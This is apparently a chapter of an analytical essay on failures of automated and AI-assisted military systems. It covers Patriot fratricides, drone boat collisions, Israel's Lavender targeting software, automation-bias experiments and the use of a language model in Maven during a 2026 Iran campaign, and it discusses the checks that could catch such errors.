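The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile Patriot engaged.

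That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

With nine real missiles, friendly aircraft would cause nearly a third of the alarms. In a heavy attack with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would produce only one false alarm for every 1,000 real ones. The board described Patriot's largely automatic protocol as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war.

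Patriot's combat record can look excellent or alarming, depending on the measure. It shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have little reason to restrict the automatic mode. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft on fewer than one sortie in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 flights without a mistake, three times as many as the coalition flew in the war. Simulation can replace many of those flights, but only if it includes failed transponders and interference.

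### Where each fault entered

| Stage | What went wrong | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The missile criteria covered weapons from around the world, and the automatic mode gave operators few points at which to intervene. | Engineers run recorded friendly flights through the criteria and tighten them for the local threat. |
| Testing | Exercises had already shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the fault remained. | Officials require a fix, or another safeguard, before deployment. |
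| Fielding | The battery lacked Mode 1 codes and its communications equipment, and planners had not allowed for Patriot's position when they set flight routes. | The unit confirms its codes, links and local air routes before it may fire. |
| Training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. | Instructors include friendly aircraft that look like missiles. |
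| Use | An order to prepare launchers became an order to fire. | Every order to change launcher status includes a check of the firing mode. |

The British summary and the board's summary do not list the conditions that Patriot's pre-war tests left out. Missing tests were only part of the problem, since the Army also had several warnings. Hawley mentions reports of near misses in 1991 and similar incidents in later operational tests. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated command and control, and 12 years later a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army had meanwhile put less experienced crews on the system and cut their training.

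Those crews had the authority to hold fire. But if the missile symbols in a drill are nearly always correct, trainees get little practice in doubting the display, and their instructors can't find out whether they would. The Army's inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the operator.

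### What investigators recommended and what changed

The British board made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination over airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. If the Tornado's transponder did not work at any point in the mission, as the evidence suggests, the check after take-off would have revealed the fault hours before the crew encountered the Patriot battery. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

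The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving air defence units a better shared picture, letting operators control more of Patriot's major actions, and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. The board was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix Mode 4's known weakness properly.

The Air Force made the quickest change by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can ask for permission. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war and the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

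The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question its classifications. But it did not make courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley found that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

Identification and communications failed again in December 2024, two decades after the board's report, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The ship was using a different air defence system. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that its strike group had entered the area only seven days earlier. According to one account of the inquiry, reported in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super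 Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine wrote soon afterwards that most people suspected a Patriot battery, but that anonymous sources had blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, so the case can't yet count as another Patriot failure. It does match the board's forecast that crews would have to deal with aircraft and missiles at the same time.

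### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off California when one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat from the other company hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed.

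Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told the news agency that both accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. The company said it stood behind its product's safety, and the pause does not show that its software was at fault.

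### How two working programs can fail together

A drone boat may use its builder's controller but take orders from another company's autonomy software. Even if both companies test their own programs thoroughly, they can make different assumptions about the messages the programs exchange.

Suppose the autonomy software sends the controller a speed every second, and its engineers assume that the boat will stop if the messages stop. The software passes its tests on a simulator that works this way. The controller's engineers assume that a boat should keep its last speed through a brief loss of signal, so that it doesn't drift into a collision. The controller passes its tests too, with a program that always sends a zero to stop the boat. At sea, an operator switches off the autonomy software so that another boat can tow this one. The software shuts down without sending a zero, so the controller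 still holds an order for 15 knots. When someone re-engages the engine, the boat surges forward.

A collision can happen in a similar way. Suppose a boat moving at 22 knots stalls and stops transmitting. If a second boat's software keeps estimating the first boat's position from its last message, after ten seconds the estimate will be about 113 metres ahead of the stalled boat. The second boat's planned route then looks clear even though the stalled boat is blocking it. Both examples are invented, and the real causes may have been different.

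Engineers can prevent such failures by agreeing on exactly what each message means, what the absence of a message means and how old a message may be. They have to maintain this agreement because each supplier updates its software. If four programs each have three versions in service, they can run together in 81 combinations, and testers will probably have tried only a few.

The F/A-18 shootdown involved much the same kind of mismatch between a person and a program. The tactical director used "ready" to mean "prepare", but a launcher made ready in automatic mode would fire. The familiar order had this new effect because launchers were being kept on standby, a sensible precaution after the Tornado shootdown.

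### The Navy's drone boats since the accidents

In December 2025 the Navy created one office to consolidate 47 separate uncrewed programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *GAO* instead gives the total as about 200 projects from 25 offices. Both describe a GAO audit which found that the Navy had developed boats, aircraft and submarines separately, had no office dedicated to the technologies they all need, and fixed requirements before it had developed the technology. GAO finished the classified version in March 2025, before the collision, so the audit does not explain what caused it. A single office could still make it easier to impose one set of message rules on every supplier.

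In July 2026, US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike an Iranian naval base, and a BlackSea boat took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). These uses show that the boats can complete a mission, but not how often they fail or whether engineers have fixed the 2025 faults.

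The BlackSea boats are also taking on more roles. Sarah Weinstein, who commands the Navy division that ran the live-fire exercise, said the boats started with a limited set of skills and now do escort and surveillance too. She added that "we don't even know where we're going to take it yet". Experimenting is a good way to find uses for a new boat, but each new role can take it outside the conditions of earlier tests.

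### Were these AI failures?

None of the faults the British board listed requires machine learning. Engineers made a rule too broad, a unit lacked its codes and equipment, and a training course did not cover false alarms. The drone boats may have suffered from an ordinary software mismatch. One could conclude that armed forces need better engineering and training, and that special rules for AI would be a distraction.

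This is largely right about the causes, but AI weapons also need codes, radio links and trained crews, so they have these faults as well as their own. Machine learning also makes the repair harder. The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones, but a neural network would have had no written criteria to tighten. Retraining the network on descending Tornados might have taught it to distinguish them from missiles better than any written rule could, but engineers would then have had to repeat its earlier tests.

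Hawley instead thinks the decisive change comes when people stop operating a system and start supervising it, because they are poor at staying alert for hours and then taking over in a minute. That applies whether engineers wrote the system's rules or training produced them. The Patriot case supports his view, since its written rules did not help a crew who had not learned how broad those rules were. The readable rules seem to have helped the investigators afterwards more than the people deciding whether to fire.

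### Checks before and after fielding

Integration tests should use the equipment and software versions that will go into service, and testers should deliberately break the connections. On the boats, they should stop and delay messages, restart one program while the other runs, and switch modes during a tow. Shield AI and HII ran their autonomy programs together on one boat for three days in October 2025, according to a Janes report based on their press release. Such a trial is far more useful than separate tests, but a buyer would also want to know which faults the companies introduced and how the boat responded.

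The crew should then rehearse with the system's real network. Instructors could present a Patriot crew with a night of ordinary air traffic, including one friendly jet with a dead transponder, and cut the crew's link to headquarters. If the crew fires on the jet, the unit discovers the problem before anyone is killed. A rehearsal with the battery's actual equipment would also have shown that the Mode 1 codes and communications suite were missing. Commanders might have deployed the battery anyway, since troops needed protection from missiles, but they could have routed aircraft around it or restricted its authority to fire.

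Limits on automatic modes work best when they depend on the threat. A unit could allow automatic fire during a mass missile attack and require a person's approval when many friendly aircraft are flying. It could also tell crews to use more of the time they have before firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting would probably have led the software to reclassify the jet. Against a real missile, waiting could leave the battery without time for a second shot, so commanders need to set the rule in advance. The standby arrangement showed that any limit also needs testing.

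Staged release exposes fewer people to faults that the tests missed. A navy could start with one boat in an empty area, then run two boats far apart, and allow close formations or towing only after a set number of hours without an unexplained fault. Someone should hold a stop control that does not pass through the autonomy software. Testers should repeat the relevant stage after an update.

Incident reports let other units learn from what one unit discovers. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the investigating officer recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so that they could change their practices, according to Air Force Times (2025). A unit is more likely to report a fault early if its members do not expect to be blamed for a design problem. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding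 the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the engagement, but Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Near misses should also be reported, because they reveal faults before a worse accident happens. A boat accelerated under tow weeks before the collision. If both accidents involved communication between onboard and external software, suspending tests of that connection after the first might have prevented the second.

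## How operators used the Lavender system in Gaza

Operators can change what a system does without altering its software, by choosing how much of its output to accept and how closely to check it. A disputed example is Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers used in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Officers who worked with Lavender say it scored people by how likely they were to be militants. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call it a database and deny that it makes such predictions.

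### What the officers described

The first detailed account was *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets.

In earlier wars, they said, the army marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes. An officer cross-checked the evidence against each commander by hand, then found out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October the army decided to mark every member of Hamas's military wing for attack at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

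Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that number was a peak and that it changed with the army's definition of a Hamas operative.

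About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the officers said, they were to treat a mark almost as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm from a voice that the person was male. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home so that the air force could bomb the house.

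### The army's account and the remaining evidence

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), a web page last updated on 19 October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says its procedures do not allow anyone to identify a person as a target solely because that person appears in the database. A trained analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians in that attack. The army argues that such tools reduce errors by helping analysts find relevant facts among vast numbers of intercepts, images and documents.

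In a separate statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers.

Some of the conflict arises because the army describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say they did. Both could be right if units under pressure cut corners. But the two sides also disagree about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and there other evidence favours the officers. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished in the NZ Herald, cites three people familiar with the systems who said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be members of a militant group. +972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by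 the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with his team choosing the threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. +972 does not quote him naming Lavender.

The Post's sources described more varied checks. Analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said at times the only check was that the target was male.

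*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation to argue that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The evidence does not fully support this, since the Post also reported cases with no real check. Practice most likely differed between units and changed over time.

The officers' accounts of the timing are not fully consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Others said permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in, and one said the tracking programs did not cover everyone Lavender had marked until ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have worked in different places and may be remembering different phases.

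*‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), the Guardian's report from the same day, relied on the same six officers, so it is not independent confirmation. Sophia Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that her interviewees confirmed the army had used Lavender widely. But with so many anonymous sources, readers cannot tell whether some spoke to more than one outlet. Neither side has published the scores, the thresholds, the sample check or a log of decisions. Outsiders therefore do not know how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, or how long a typical check took.

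### From a score to a list

To turn scores into a list, somebody picks a threshold and the software selects everyone above it. In an invented example, 30,000 of 1,000,000 people are fighters. With a strict threshold, a model flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. A looser threshold raises those shares to 95 and 3 per cent.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
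|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Other people on the list | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 26% | 51% |

The strict list is about as long as Lavender's reported peak, but this is a coincidence, and the example does not estimate Lavender's error rate. A small error rate adds up here as it did in the example of Maven's tank alerts, because 1 per cent of the 970,000 people who are not fighters is 9,700. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate, here written *b*. If *h* is the share of fighters the model flags and *f* the share of others it flags, then

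share of the list that is wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* ÷ [*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

If only 10,000 of the million people were fighters, 52 per cent of the people listed by the same model with the strict threshold would not be fighters. A model that officers tested in a district with many fighters would therefore produce a much less accurate list in a district with few.

Staff sampled names from Lavender's own list, so the reported 10 per cent error rate already accounts for the share of Hamas members in the population. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people had no affiliation with Hamas. But if the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent. Staff also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. Many such people are civilians under the law of war,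 so a name could count as correct in the sample even if the person was not a lawful target.

### Moving the threshold

The sample also tested only the threshold used at the time. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, his unit attacked at a lower threshold because commanders were shouting for more targets. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police and civil defence staff.

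In the invented example, loosening the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people. About 93 per cent of the added names are therefore wrong, compared with 51 per cent of the whole list. If an army had already attacked most of the people on the strict list, its next targets would come almost entirely from the added names. The weights and code would be unchanged, and the original accuracy figure would still be true of the strict list, but a commander could learn almost nothing from it about that day's targets.

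Changes in people's behaviour in Gaza could also change the list, even if the threshold stayed the same. According to the Post, frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. On 13 October 2023, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024). After that, a new address could mean either that someone was hiding from the army or that they had obeyed its order. One of the officers in +972 said that people in Gaza constantly change phones in wartime, lose them or give them to relatives. This is distribution shift, as in Maven's trouble with snow, but here the war had changed people's habits rather than the scenery. Engineers may have adjusted the model for this, but none of the officers describes such a change.

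A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on those workers' phone records will associate their calling patterns with militants and give high scores to other people with similar patterns. Testers who use the same loose definition will count those people as correct identifications.

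### What confirmation can catch

Checking that a marked person is male catches an error only when that person is a woman. Suppose ten of every 100 names are wrong and eight of those are men. The check removes the two women and leaves eight errors among 98 names, so the error rate falls from 10 to about 8 per cent. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from a Hamas member giving his phone to his son, his brother or another man, and this check cannot detect any of those mistakes.

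An independent source can help much more. Suppose a human source confirms 80 per cent of the fighters on the invented list and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the non-fighters. Suppose also that a second source has the same error rates and makes its errors independently of the first.

| Confirmation required | Share wrong, strict threshold | Share wrong, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 51% |
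| One source | 4% | 11% |
| Two sources | 0.6% | 1.6% |

On these figures, cutting the requirement from two sources to one makes the list about seven times as error-prone, and dropping the last source increases errors even more. Requiring two sources leaves 36 per cent of the fighters on the list unconfirmed. A commander who thinks those fighters will kill soldiers or civilians next week has a real reason to relax the rule. One person who spoke to the Post thought it was acceptable to halve the checking in wartime, but objected that units sometimes skipped it entirely.

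As with the two Patriot batteries, the benefit disappears if the sources share an error. If the software relied on a phone that a Hamas member has since given away, an informant who says the phone belongs to that member adds nothing.

A wrong name also undermines the later assessment of civilian harm. Two officers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. The IDF denies using fixed categories and says it assesses each strike individually. On either account, the army assumes the attack will kill a militant. If the man is a civilian, there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family, however accurately analysts have counted the people in the house.

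### Do people trust a machine too much?

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, might explain the 20-second checks. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in an online experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

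Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change or keep their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

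People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from an AI, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most inclined to rely on it too much.

But the advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and it may be sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice. They were also members of the public whose mistakes would not kill anyone.

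Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent.

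They name military education and training in AI as a possible cause, but don't claim to have proved it. Skill at the task may also be a cause. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can recognise the aircraft themselves need advice less. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed some of this effect, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with AI in that time.

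Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure may be too high. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count may include many rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in training. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. An officer who has heard that a sample of Lavender's list was 90 per cent accurate may likewise become less cautious, even after someone has lowered the threshold.

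### A bias or a policy?

The participants in these experiments made their own judgement before receiving advice. According to the officers, a Lavender operator started with a name the software had already marked and had little chance to form an independent view. Reliance on the software could therefore be much greater in practice than in the experiments.

Psychology does not fully explain the officers' accounts, because they knew about the errors. One said the protocol was to proceed without being sure about a particular person, because the results were statistically acceptable. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If their account is right, the army had decided to accept a certain number of wrong names, and even an alert officer who followed instructions would have approved them. More generally, Kahn and colleagues attribute over-reliance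 to the organisation when it instructs staff through its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

Individual habits may still have played a part. A 2016 review found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. B. said his unit checked for mistakes at first but stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. For much the same reason, Patriot crews had little practice in doubting their displays.

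Testing only the software can mislead buyers. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) notes that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people can. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time and its users catch 10 per cent of its mistakes, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and its users catch 70 per cent. With their users' corrections, the first gets 95.5 per cent of decisions right and the second 97 per cent. Testing people and software together is hard to do well because software can run thousands of cases, while each participant can judge only a few. Testers would also need to count the correct outputs that people wrongly overrule.

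### Would explanations have helped?

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for users to need help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were especially useful when the AI was wrong.

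The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explanations mainly benefit the people who design and repair a system and matter much less to the soldiers who use it. He thinks good teamwork between people and machines is more important, and warns that an explanation can make a system seem less error-prone than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that prompt users to verify outputs themselves work better.

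Wood's argument is strong for a weapon that recognises tanks, because a soldier with a camera can often see whether the object is a tank. It is weaker for Lavender, because nobody can see from a photograph that a man belongs to an armed group, so an officer has to judge the evidence that produced the score. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the analyst and the commander both need to understand how a model reached a target and its level of certainty.

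Suppose the screen shows that a man shared a chat group with a known militant, changed phones twice and uses a handset that once belonged to a Hamas member. An officer can read this in 20 seconds and may find it convincing, but finding out who has the handset now could take hours. If the officer has only seconds to decide, the explanation would probably increase their confidence without helping them catch an error. A better screen might show when anyone last confirmed the phone's user, list innocent explanations for the pattern, and hide the score until the officer had recorded a judgement.

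Information about where a finding came from can also be lost as it passes from one person to the next. The Post's sources said an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. The army's procedure requires an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander to take part, but if the officer and commander see only a conclusion, they can't tell when it needs a closer look.

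The problem may grow as armies add more software to the chain. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that Unit 8200 trained a language model on intercepted calls and messages to understand spoken Arabic. The army declined to answer questions about it. According to the Post, an earlier internal audit had found that some of the army's Arabic-language tools misunderstood important slang. If a program that summarises calls makes such a mistake, a program that scores people could score someone as if the summary were correct.

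### Checks that operators and auditors could apply

An army can treat a new threshold like a new version of the model and test it again before anyone acts on the longer list. The person who approves the change should not be the one under pressure to produce targets. Staff could check a random sample of 300 names at each threshold, which is enough to easily distinguish a list with 10 per cent errors from one with 26 per cent. They should also check the newly added names separately, since errors are likely to be most common among them. At five hours a name, the longest vetting time the Post reported, checking 300 names would take 1,500 hours. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, so if each worked eight hours a day, together they could finish the test in less than a day.

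A minimum review time is more practical than it may seem. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about eight days' work for the same 300 soldiers if they did nothing else. It would take longer in practice because they had other targets to vet. A minimum time would not ensure that tired officers pay attention. To check, supervisors could add the records of known civilians to the queue, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and measure how many the officers reject.

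Confirmation should come from evidence that does not depend on the phone or record that produced the score. RUSI's commentary recommends such corroboration unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, and ideally even then. The rule should also state what happens when no second source exists, because units are most likely to make exceptions then.

Each decision needs a log of the score, the threshold, the model version, the evidence the officer opened, the time spent and the reason for approval. A label showing that a name came from an algorithm should stay with the name all the way to the commander. With such records, investigators could settle most of the dispute between the army and Lavender's former users in a few weeks. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs its own legal review, but a reviewer would need the same information.

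Training would help operators recognise common errors, such as a phone that has changed hands. The West Point results also give some reason to think that military education can reduce blind trust. But a trained officer also needs permission and enough time to reject a name.

Finally, auditors should find out who was actually in the buildings the army attacked, using hospital records, witnesses and captured documents as well as the army's own files. They should also sample marked people whom the army did not attack, since those it attacked may not be typical of everyone on the list. They must not treat Lavender's mark as proof that a dead man was a militant. If the army recorded him as a militant only because Lavender had marked him, the audit would count the strike as a success even if he was not one, and developers who trained the next version on that record would repeat the error.

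## Language models in the 2026 Iran campaign and in crisis simulations

Whereas Lavender gave each person a score, the software that American planners used against Iran in 2026 could read reports, answer questions and draft plans. It could do this because it included a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war.

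The planners worked in the Maven Smart System, command software that Palantir built as Project Maven grew beyond image recognition. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system puts intelligence from well over a hundred sources on one map. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. A separate layer lets users question a language model in ordinary English, have it analyse documents and build assistants with it. That model was Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks.

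### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and CSIS says that Maven helped them do it. The Washington Post reported in early March that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during planning (quoted in Reece, 2026). Maven also issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A commentary in War on the Rocks goes further than this public evidence supports, saying that Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in those 24 hours.

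Many targets had other origins. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and other sources said that many locations came from Israeli intelligence (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

Accounts of Claude's own role differ. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), said it was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface to Maven's other models. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed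 sources, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

The reports are clearer about which kinds of work Maven as a whole did and which stayed with people.

| Task | What the software reportedly did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Marked objects in images and suggested locations | Maintained the target databases and checked the suggestions |
| Ranking | Ordered targets by importance | Set the aims of the campaign |
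| Summarising | Condensed intelligence reports and answered questions | Judged whether the summaries were right |
| Proposing | Matched targets with weapons and drafted courses of action | Reviewed the plans, with legal advice |
| Deciding | Nothing, according to the Pentagon | Approved each target, usually at the level of a three-star commander |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if that is true, the software can still have a lot of influence. If planners have 3,000 candidate targets and can strike 1,000 on the first day, the software's ranking largely determines which ones a commander considers.

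Maven's language functions also handled too much text for anyone to check everything they produced. Peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text. CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users, or an average of 250,000 tokens each, which is about what a very heavy civilian user uses in a day. Much of the use probably came from software processing documents in bulk.

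### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

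The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that the school later had three public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the main US target database, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

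Several people had a chance to catch the error. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after that. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders then bypassed warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

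Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

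These statements are compatible. An old record explains why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody removed it. CNN's account complicates the second explanation, since commanders who bypassed a warning were not relying on software to provide one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Some staff may never have seen them, or so many old entries may have carried a warning that it no longer stood out.

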